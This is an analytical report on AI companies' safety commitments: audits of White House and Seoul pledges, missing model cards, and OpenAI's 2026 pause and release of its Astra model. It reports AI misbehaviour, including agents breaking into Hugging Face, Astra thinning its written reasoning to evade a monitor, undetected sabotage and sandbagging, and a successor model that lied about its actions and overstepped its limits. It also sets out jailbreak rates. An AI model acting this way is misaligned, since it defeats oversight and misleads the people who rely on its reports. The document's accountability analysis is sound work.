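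In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 items, each taken word for word from the original text. They gave a company one point for an item if its own public documents showed it had done what the item required, and none otherwise. For example, a company earned the point for "empowering trust and safety teams" if it identified such a team and indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. They ignored leaks and press reports, and stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024.

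Scoring 16 companies on 30 items produced 480 scores. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 scores (75.6%). The whole team then discussed the other 117. Companies earned the point in about half of the final scores, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The actual agreement was roughly midway between that and full agreement. The two researchers disagreed on about seven items per company, and each item is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small gaps between companies mean little.

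The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Commitment | Items | Average | A telling result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% | Only Anthropic described a program for detecting insider threats to its models |
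| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find flaws) | 3 | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared private information with the government |
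| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered trust and safety teams |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do, and five reported safety tests |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | Half of the companies made no audio or images |

The public reporting results are perhaps the most revealing because they come from a single commitment. Every company described its model's abilities, which also helps to sell the model, but fewer than a third earned the point for reporting safety tests. That count depends on a strict scoring rule. Microsoft and Nvidia published some safety results but got no point because those results didn't cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

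The first seven signatories' total scores averaged 69.0%, and those of the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. This gap doesn't show that eager signatories are more reliable, because the two groups signed only two months apart and both had more than 15 months to act before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Inflection's result supports this, because the company signed in July but scored 36.7%, like many of the later companies. The other six early signatories averaged 74.4%, and they were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time. The advantage of signing early therefore can't be separated from the advantage of being a large developer with staff to write safety documents.

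### Points for doing nothing

Companies that made no audio or images automatically received all four points for marking AI-generated content. Palantir received these four points, plus all three for protecting model weights because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer. These seven points were half of its total of 14. If only the 23 items that applied to it are counted, Palantir's score falls from 47% to 30%.

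The same rule explains an inconsistency in the paper. The abstract gives the average for protecting weights as 17%, while the results section gives 22.9%. Changing Palantir's score from full marks to zero lowers the average from 22.9% to 17%. Both figures are poor, and this is still the weakest commitment, but a decision about a single company moved the average by six points. It is safer to leave out items that don't apply and divide by the number that remain.

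In other cases Wang and colleagues were generous, crediting any constructive step that met a minimum standard, whatever else the company was doing. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers acknowledge that promises this vague may not mean much.

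### Who published a framework on time

The Seoul commitments' promise to publish a safety framework should be easy to check. The framework was due on 10 February 2025, when the next summit opened in Paris.

METR listed the same twelve frameworks in March and December 2025, and the same six signatories had published none by either date. Most companies therefore either acted around the deadline or didn't act at all. xAI was a partial exception, since it had only a draft in March and finished it afterwards.

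METR's list includes no explanation from the six companies. MiniMax and 01.AI joined just days before the summit, MLex (2025) reported, so they could have cited lack of time at first. But Magic and Nvidia joined at the same time and did publish frameworks, and lack of time had stopped being a valid excuse long before December.

Fewer companies pass when an audit checks what a framework contains as well as whether it exists. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, reported on 19 February that ten of the original sixteen signatories had failed to fulfill every part of the promise. It gave six of them an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although each had published a document. By METR's list, ten of the same sixteen companies had a framework or a draft a few weeks later. The compliance rate is therefore 63% if having a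 document is enough, but 38% if the document must contain everything promised.

Even an auditor who checks only a framework's contents has to decide what counts as a promise. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The Seoul text contains no exception based on what competitors do. An auditor could reasonably count Google DeepMind's document as a framework but not as a promise to keep risks below a threshold.

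### Models released without their safety documents

Companies also promised, at the White House and in Seoul, to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. Developers usually do this in a "model card" or "system card", a document describing how they built and tested a model. Several important releases in 2025 came without one, or with one that had very little detail. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) describe the following cases.

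| Model | What happened | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | The first card came three weeks after release and was six pages long | More documents were "forthcoming"; Google also called the release "experimental" |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | The card came weeks after release | None reported |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | OpenAI said it would publish no safety report | It was "not a frontier model" |
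| Meta's Llama 4 | Researchers criticized the card as short and lacking detail | None reported |

xAI's Grok 4, which came out without a published safety report, belongs in the same group.

OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 has some support in the text of the commitments. The White House commitments covered models more powerful than the existing frontier, and the Seoul commitments covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. OpenAI said its o3 and o4-mini models did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. If so, it probably didn't have to report on GPT-4.1 under either agreement. The weakness of these commitments is that they let a company release a very capable model without a report as long as a better one exists.

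Google couldn't use that explanation because it was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as ahead of competitors by "meaningful margins". Its defense instead depended on what kind of release this was.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, item by item

Google made the model free to everyone on 25 March 2025. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by a group that campaigns to pause AI development, records that on 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini explained the missing card by calling the release experimental. Google published a card on 16 April, 22 days after the public first had access, when it released a "preview" version that was essentially the same model. The card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added that "third party external testers" had been involved, without naming them. In May it said a fuller report would come with the final version.

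On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its commitments, in a letter published by PauseAI (2025). Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that UK AISI and other outsiders had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. But by Google's account, UK AISI received Gemini 2.5 only after its release on 25 March.

Four parts of the Seoul text are relevant to the dispute. For two of them, whether the company kept its promise depends on whether "deployment" begins when the public first gets access or when the company releases the final version.

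| Promise | If deployment means first public access | If deployment means the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deploying the model | Kept, if Google's account of its internal tests is true | Kept, on the same condition |
| Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" when assessing risks | Doubtful: UK AISI got the model too late, and Google gave no dates for the other testers | Probably kept |
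| Report capabilities and limitations publicly | 22 days late | On time |
| Explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders are involved | Broken until at least August | Broken until at least August |

On the same facts, Google passes one item out of four under one reading and three out of four under the other. These scores also depend on how the auditor interprets individual promises. The promise to report capabilities gives no date, so an auditor who added no deadline would pass Google on that item under both readings. The phrase "as appropriate" arguably lets Google decide that it needed no outside evaluation before release.

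First public access seems the better reading of "deployment". People can misuse a model from the day they can reach it, whatever the company calls the release, and a company that could postpone its duties by labeling a model "experimental" would have little reason to remove the label. Google also has less room to dispute the White House text, which refers to public releases, because a free model open to everyone is hard to describe as anything else. But the lawmakers had to ask Google in their letter to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, because the Seoul text does not say so.

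The last item is the strongest charge because it doesn't depend on the release date. In April, Google declined to tell Fortune whether any government institute had tested the model, and it named UK AISI only after the lawmakers complained. Companies may withhold sensitive details about how they carry out most of the Seoul commitments, but this exception doesn't cover the promise to explain who else is involved. Google's best defense is that its brief line about external testers was an explanation. PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the promise about assessing risks before deployment, but of explicitly violating the promise to explain the role of governments.

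### Audits in 2026

No official body ruled on the Gemini case, because none was responsible for doing so. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks remained limited, partly because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standardized external audit exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed that third parties rigorously assess leading companies' safety and security practices.

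The Future of Life Institute's index is the closest thing to a regular check, but its grades combine promises kept with general good practice. In the July 2026 edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These changes give some indication of the two companies' overall conduct, but they don't show which promises either company broke.

Auditing frameworks is also difficult in a way that Wang and colleagues mostly avoided. The White House text stayed the same after the companies signed it, but a company can rewrite its own framework, and Axios reported that several have since weakened their promises to pause. If a company deletes a promise before it falls due, an audit of the current text won't count that promise as broken. The auditor should score the version that was in force when outsiders began to rely on it, and record the deletion separately, since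 amending a promise is not the same as breaking it.

### What silence means

Almost all of this evidence comes from what companies publish about themselves. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments. A company could have kept the other seven and still scored zero on them if it published nothing about them. As with the scores for framework texts, it could also have earned points for a program that worked badly.

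A company's silence is stronger evidence that it broke a promise when a company that had kept the promise would probably have said so. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of companies have a program for catching insider threats, but only one in five of those describes it publicly, for fear of helping thieves. Of every 100 companies, 88 would then be silent, and 48 of those (55%) would have a program. If nine in ten described their program instead, only 6 of the 46 silent companies (13%) would have one. This suggests that the 23% for protecting weights is weak evidence of bad security, while failing to publish a safety report is nearly conclusive evidence of a broken promise, since the promise was to publish it.

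Secrecy does not fully excuse the low score on weights. At least one developer earned each of those three points without compromising its security, so others could probably have said more. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what would count as fulfilling them, apply only to companies for which they make sense, and require a public account of what each company has done, for instance after six months. They praise Anthropic for a page that lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken on each. Such a page makes checking easier, but the company's claims still need checking. Salesforce, for example, cited its program for rewarding people who find flaws, but got no point because it did not say that the program covered its AI systems.

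### What a good record is worth

In the White House audit, describing a model's abilities counts as much as testing it for every listed danger. A simple total can therefore rank the wrong company higher. If one developer keeps nine easy promises and breaks a tenth that would have delayed its main product, it scores 90%. Another that accepts the delay but neglects four pieces of paperwork scores 60%. Anyone relying on the companies to prevent a catastrophe should prefer the second. Auditors could reduce this problem by separately reporting the promises that required sacrifices and what each company gave up to keep them.

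That would not have helped much with the White House commitments, because none of the 30 items required a company to cancel a release or stop a training run. OpenAI's 83.3% is decent evidence that it follows through on testing and disclosure, but very weak evidence about whether it would halt its most valuable project, because a company unwilling to do so could have earned the same score.

Outsiders learn more when a developer breaks an easy promise than when it keeps one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all developers would keep a difficult promise to stop, and that 95% of those publish their safety reports on time, compared with 80% of the rest. A report that arrives on time raises the chance that its developer would stop from 50% to only 54%, because most developers that wouldn't stop also publish on time. A late report lowers the chance to 20%. The real drop may be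 smaller, because a late report can come from a disorganized team in a company whose leaders would still stop when it mattered. But a developer that can't publish a safety report on time, when a few weeks' delay would do it little harm, has given outsiders some reason to doubt that it would stop when the delay is long and a rival is close behind.

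## A promise put to the test: OpenAI's Astra model in 2026

Most of the promises in these audits required little of the companies, but in August 2026 OpenAI faced one that required much more. It had promised in its Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" if a model reached Critical cyber capability, until it had specified safeguards for that level. Its new model, Astra, seemed to be at or near that level. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public notice. This is probably the closest thing so far to a public test of a promise to stop development.

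### From the first notice to the release

OpenAI was already slowing down when the notice came out. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could involve running code or reaching the internet. It then reviewed the paused work item by item to decide what could resume. The pause also stopped some of Astra's training, although Astra was not involved in the break-in.

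| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run for longer |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Reported that the largest run and many other pieces of work were still on hold |
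| 28 August | Restarted the largest run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

It is unclear how much of this the framework caused. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down, and Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But on 1 September, OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the break-in alone. OpenAI didn't say when the pause began. If it began soon after the first security alert on 19 July, it was over or nearly over by 7 August, and the promise about Critical models didn't cause it.

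The framework's effect is easier to see in what OpenAI did on 7 August. Until then, it had required its new monitoring only for training and evaluations in which models used tools. Once it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to everything Astra did with tools. It also paused Astra work that lacked the stricter controls, including work unrelated to the July incident.

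### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI based the Critical rating mainly on attacks that its own experts watched. The experts could supervise the model for safety but couldn't give it ideas or steer it away from dead ends.

Besides the browser attack, Astra broke the defenses of a widely used operating system. According to OpenAI, it found several unknown flaws and within 12 hours had a working way to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. OpenAI also built a test from 20 serious, recently published flaws, because Astra might have learned about older ones in training. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

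OpenAI also gave Astra 22 pieces of software similar to some that it uses internally, such as programs that control what a model can reach on the internet. Astra broke 10 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. This bears directly on whether OpenAI could contain Astra, though OpenAI says it doesn't depend on any of these programs alone because other protections surround them.

In tests by the outside company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest.

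This is strong evidence that Astra could defeat some well-defended systems, but a browser and an operating system don't clearly amount to the "many" hardened systems in the Critical threshold. OpenAI could have used that word to argue for a lower rating. It chose the more cautious reading, even though that meant more work and a later release.

### What OpenAI added and what it cost

OpenAI had two dangers to guard against: people might use Astra for attacks, or Astra might attack something on its own initiative.

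To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. On a set of cyber prompts written to trick earlier models, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 would still have about an 83% chance of getting at least one past the refusals (1 − 0.915²⁰). The attacker would then have to get past OpenAI's filters, which this test did not include. Four outside companies tested the model with those filters in place, and none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company added protections against them.

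OpenAI also restricted who could use Astra's most dangerous skills. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI limited the model at release to defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws. When asked to write a working demonstration of an attack, Astra succeeded in 2.4% of cases under its normal safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a setting for security workers OpenAI has vetted. The model still has the ability, so public safety depends partly on how well OpenAI vets people and protects their accounts.

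To prevent unauthorized actions, OpenAI trained Astra to stay within the limits of its task and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. Automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it. OpenAI developed this system for internal use and extended it to customers when it released Astra.

These measures took a lot of computing power. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to what the monitored work needs, and one part of the search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 chip-hours, or about 23 years on a single chip. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures for them.

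Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that false alarms could also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but for customers who use the model through their own software, the task would stop.

### The risks OpenAI said remained

When OpenAI released Astra, it reported that its monitors had become less reliable. The monitors depend heavily on the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehavior. Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. UK AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve math problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. When told to evade the monitors,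 Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage without triggering the most serious kind of alarm.

OpenAI warned that a monitor might miss a harmful action or react only after the harm was done. For some requests from customers' software, the monitor can send an alert but can't stop the model automatically. The company added that if later models became harder to monitor at a similar rate, it would soon be much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehavior.

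OpenAI went ahead mainly because Astra broke rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that Astra is safe enough. In a simulation by UK AISI, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 attempts at a difficult cyber task when its instructions didn't mention internet access. It did so in 2 of 500 attempts when the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so these rates may not apply to real work.

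### The conduct compared with the text

The table sets the main provisions of the April 2025 framework beside what OpenAI did.

| What OpenAI had written | What it did | Was it kept? |
|---|---|---|
| A model that it forecasts will reach Critical needs extra safeguards during development | Tightened controls on 7 August, before it had confirmed the rating | Yes, though the warning came late |
| It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | Was still planning the update on 18 August | No, but this was an expectation and not a promise |
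| It will halt further development until it has specified Critical safeguards | Paused Astra work that fell short of the new controls and let other Astra work continue | Depends on what "halt" means |
| Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development | Isolated the work, encrypted the model and monitored its use of tools | Plausibly, but OpenAI set no measurable limit |
| Safeguards must do the same before release | Its leadership decided that they did, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Yes, by OpenAI's own judgment |
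| It will publish its test results, safeguards and reasons for release | Published a long safety report on the day of release | Yes |
| It will have outsiders test the model when this is warranted and feasible | Gave access to several organizations | Yes, but some had only a few days |

In another provision, OpenAI wrote that if a High or Critical model showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine its own safeguards, the case for those safeguards would still have to hold. Astra showed some of both. In one test, OpenAI told it to attack a decoy and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Nobody asked Astra to hide anything, but it wrote less reasoning, and the monitor missed some of the attacks. A second monitor, which could also see Astra's actions, caught all of them.

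OpenAI can fairly cite that result in defense of its safeguards. Its case is weaker on deliberate underperformance, which it concluded it probably could not detect reliably. The framework suggests either finding a test that overcomes the problem or assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. OpenAI had seen Astra underperform only when told to, so it may have thought neither step necessary.

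### Was a partial pause a halt?

OpenAI continued some work on Astra. On 18 August, it reported that some training and evaluations already met the stricter requirements, while a "significant number" of other activities remained paused. It moved safety work to the new secure systems first.

Someone who took "halt further development" at face value would probably have expected all training of Astra to stop, at least until OpenAI published its Critical standard, and by that reading OpenAI broke its promise.

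On a literal reading, however, the clause might never have required even one day's halt. OpenAI promised to halt once a model reached Critical, but it didn't announce that Astra had done so until 1 September, and by then it had specified its safeguards. OpenAI would then have done everything in August either voluntarily or under its separate rule on models it forecasts will reach Critical.

The clause was presumably meant to prevent dangerous work from continuing without suitable protection. OpenAI's conduct fits that purpose fairly well, because it stopped unprotected work and let protected work continue. This seems the most sensible reading of the clause, but nobody could have been sure beforehand that OpenAI would choose it. An outsider reading the same text could have expected anything from no pause to a complete stop.

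It is also unclear when OpenAI specified the Critical standard. Its 7 August notice listed types of control, such as isolated testing environments, encryption and restricted network access. If that list was enough, the duty to halt ended the day OpenAI first announced that it might apply. A statement on 18 August gave more detail, but OpenAI did not publicly set out what the safeguards had to achieve until 1 September. They had to "robustly prevent" people from using Astra for the most serious attacks, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI said in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Outsiders had two days to examine the standard before the model came out.

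None of this included a number that would count as failure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized even the High standard in 2025 as "super vague" and unclear about how much assurance would be enough. The same criticism applies to what OpenAI published about Critical models. OpenAI reported many measurements, including the 91.5% refusal rate, but an outsider can't tell whether a rate of 85% would have delayed the release.

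OpenAI's own leadership judged the safeguards sufficient after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The group based its recommendation on an internal report, parts of which were too sensitive to publish.

### Did the framework work?

There is a good case that OpenAI kept its promise. It told the public about its doubts the day after it reached them, and it acted before it had proof, when a company that regarded its framework as mere publicity could have waited for more evidence. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the slowdown as required by the framework, and according to Fortune it was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* cited the company's earlier decision to tighten controls on biology as a precedent.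 OpenAI had announced stronger safeguards in that area in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold.

Critics can accept all of this and still object that OpenAI wrote the rule it applied. Goryachev (2026) pointed this out in *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released*, within days of the first notice. OpenAI also decided what the threshold meant, which work had to stop, what the missing standard should contain and whether Astra met it. The Next Web wrote that the real test would be whether the framework held up under commercial pressure.

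Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) compared OpenAI's pauses with Anthropic's measures and concluded that "neither is stopping". That is accurate, but it would be a fair criticism of OpenAI's compliance only if the framework had required the whole company to stop.

The framework seems to have influenced, but not determined, what OpenAI did. It gave staff a recognized reason to slow down and a list of decisions to make, but those decisions could have gone differently without clearly violating the framework's terms.

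### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI canceled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety. The news broke on 28 September. OpenAI had planned to release the successor in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the new model was expected to be much better at working without human help.

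Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company held the model back because it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the limits of what it was allowed to do and one of whether it reported its actions honestly (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). A model that oversteps its instructions is more dangerous if it also misreports what it did, because people then have less chance of stopping it. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

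OpenAI did not say publicly where that bar was. Its framework sets no maximum rate of deception, so an outsider could not have predicted the decision from the text. Requiring each model to behave at least as well as the last prevents behavior from getting worse, but it also makes the earlier model the standard, and Astra had attacked outside projects in simulations.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for cancelling the model but argues that no private company should be making that decision. OpenAI had a financial reason to release the model, and cancelled it just before its annual developer event. Some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also points to OpenAI's record, including an incident in which its agents accessed Australian government medical data and the company apparently didn't tell officials for weeks.

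The argument holds even if OpenAI decided well and continues to do so. Its rivals may decide badly, and those that are behind have more to gain from taking risks. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

OpenAI gave up a release it could have used to win customers, and Jackson notes signs that investors were by then reacting badly to safety concerns. Some people will still suspect a publicity stunt, as skeptics did with Anthropic's warnings earlier in the year, and Jackson accepts that talk of danger has helped AI companies in the past. OpenAI also kept the underlying work and planned to build later versions on the same base model after improving its behavior.

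### Anthropic's Mythos model

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public. This was in one respect stricter than OpenAI's later decision to release Astra widely while blocking its most dangerous uses.

Anthropic did this two months after removing its unconditional promise to pause, so two companies with very different promises both restricted access to dangerous cyber capabilities. That makes it harder to credit OpenAI's halt clause for the restrictions on Astra, because OpenAI might have imposed similar ones without it. The clause probably influenced Astra's development more than its release.

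In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios. There was reason to doubt this, because its Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people during a UK AISI test in July.

### What a delay of a few weeks can show

OpenAI never published Astra's original release date, so the length of the delay is unknown. It may have been shorter than 27 days, because OpenAI would have needed some of that time for testing anyway, or longer, if the July pause had already set the model back.

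Even a delay of the full 27 days would have lost OpenAI little ground to rivals. A rival improving at UK AISI's February rate for cyber tasks would have gained about 14% in that time, compared with almost sixfold in a year. OpenAI's willingness to accept such a small loss is therefore only weak evidence that it would accept the loss from a year's delay.

The episode is better evidence about smaller commitments. It suggests that OpenAI will disclose an alarming test result quickly, devote substantial computing power to monitoring, and hold back a product while it finishes safeguards it knows how to build. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 suggests that it will sometimes abandon a planned release. These are real constraints, and outsiders had much less reason to expect them a year earlier.

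But OpenAI could meet its own standard for Astra within weeks. It knew how to isolate the work, encrypt the model and extend its monitoring, and had begun some of this before August. A promise to halt is hardest to keep when nobody knows how to fix the problem, because the pause then has no clear end.

Astra's release came close to raising that problem. OpenAI had found that the model was harder to monitor, did not fully understand why, and said there was "real uncertainty" about whether its efforts would keep future models monitorable. It judged the remaining risk acceptable and released the model. That may have been the right decision for Astra, but it does not show what OpenAI would do if a later model were dangerous enough to require a halt and there were no remedy to wait for.

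## Who could detect a broken promise

Most of what outsiders know about the Astra episode comes from OpenAI. If the company had continued some of the work it said it had paused, hardly anyone outside could have found out. A penalty deters a breach only if detection is likely enough, so the reliability of a promise depends partly on who could detect a breach.

The table lists the checks at OpenAI and Anthropic, from most internal to most external. One way to compare them is to imagine that a developer announces it has paused a training run, but a manager lets the run continue.

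| Check | What it can see | Whom it answers to | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | OpenAI's leadership | Nothing, because it only makes recommendations |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | What executives, staff and some outside assessors bring to it | The board | The board can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic's board | Risk reports, and quarterly updates on suspected breaches | The shareholders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Any project, if it overrules the chief executive |
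| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk reports and regular briefings | Not the shareholders | Decisions that rest mainly on comparisons with rivals |
| Employees | Their own projects and some internal reports | Their managers | Nothing, unless somebody senior acts on what they say |
| External reviewers | A nearly complete risk report | Their own organizations | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | The tools, records and people that the company opens to them | Their own organizations | Nothing |

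The employees working on a secret training run are the most likely to know about it, but they can't end it. That power belongs to the company's board, whose members see little of the work firsthand.

### Committees and boards

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges reports that staff submit, so it would learn of the secret run only if somebody told it. Information can also get lost without anyone being dishonest, as happened with news of the agents' message board before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI employees can request a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. Those who asked could notice if executives had overruled the group.

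The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page written by critics, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's own board. The second of the two who don't, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline that OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general. Most of the people who could order a halt therefore share responsibility for the company's financial results, though this doesn't prove that a director would ignore a breach.

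At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models, interprets the policy and receives reports of violations. An employee who reported the secret run might be reporting it to the person who had approved it. To address this conflict, Anthropic lets staff report to at least one executive who doesn't work under the officer. Staff can take complaints about the officer's own conduct to a member of the board.

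Anthropic's board receives a quarterly update on all such reports, whether or not the company found them to be true. If Anthropic confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it can choose whether to tell the public. The policy doesn't list the Trust as a recipient of these updates.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This is one of the few checks designed to find broken promises. It could catch a missing risk report, but it doesn't cover whether a report's reasoning was any good.

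### Reporting by staff

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets employees anonymously report a breach of the Preparedness Framework to the Compliance team. The team may pass the report to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee, or it may conclude that the right people are already dealing with it. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. OpenAI does investigate misconduct, which includes intentional violations of safety policies and unauthorized disclosure to third parties.

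OpenAI promises not to retaliate against employees who report concerns in good faith to a government body, and employees don't have to warn the company first. Its policy contains no such general promise for employees who talk to a nonprofit evaluator such as METR.

That gap became important on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

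The three reject this account and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and says the company objected to how he communicated with METR. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a 2026 commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, describes the other two cases. Jasmine Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left accessible to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

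Koch and co-authors side with the researchers and point out that OpenAI had published no further evidence for its claim. OpenAI may have had a good reason, since the evidence could contain the same sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but that may not matter much for future reporting, because employees will act on what they think could happen to them. If a company can dismiss the person it assigned to talk to evaluators over how they did it, colleagues without that assignment have a reason to say less.

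Suppose, with invented figures, that ten employees know about the secret training run and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the dismissals halve each person's chance to 10%, that falls to about 65%. If only three people know, the same halving lowers it from about 49% to 27%. Real employees influence one another, so fear could silence all of them at once, but a first report could also encourage others.

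A false statement is more likely to be challenged when more people see it. Anthropic shares its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees. If each had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a false statement, the chance that at least one would object is about 87%. Sharing the reports widely helps only with breaches that a reader could recognize.

Several people also left voluntarily that autumn. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening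 its controls and that it slows down when needed.

A resignation gets attention, and people may speak more freely once they have left. But a general warning from a former employee is weaker evidence of a broken promise than a report of a particular breach, and former employees can't see later breaches. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that safety-minded staff should leave the leading developers. If many of them did, the companies would lose the employees most likely to report a breach.

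### What an external reviewer can find

An external reviewer reads a company's argument that its models are safe enough and some of the private evidence for it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low.

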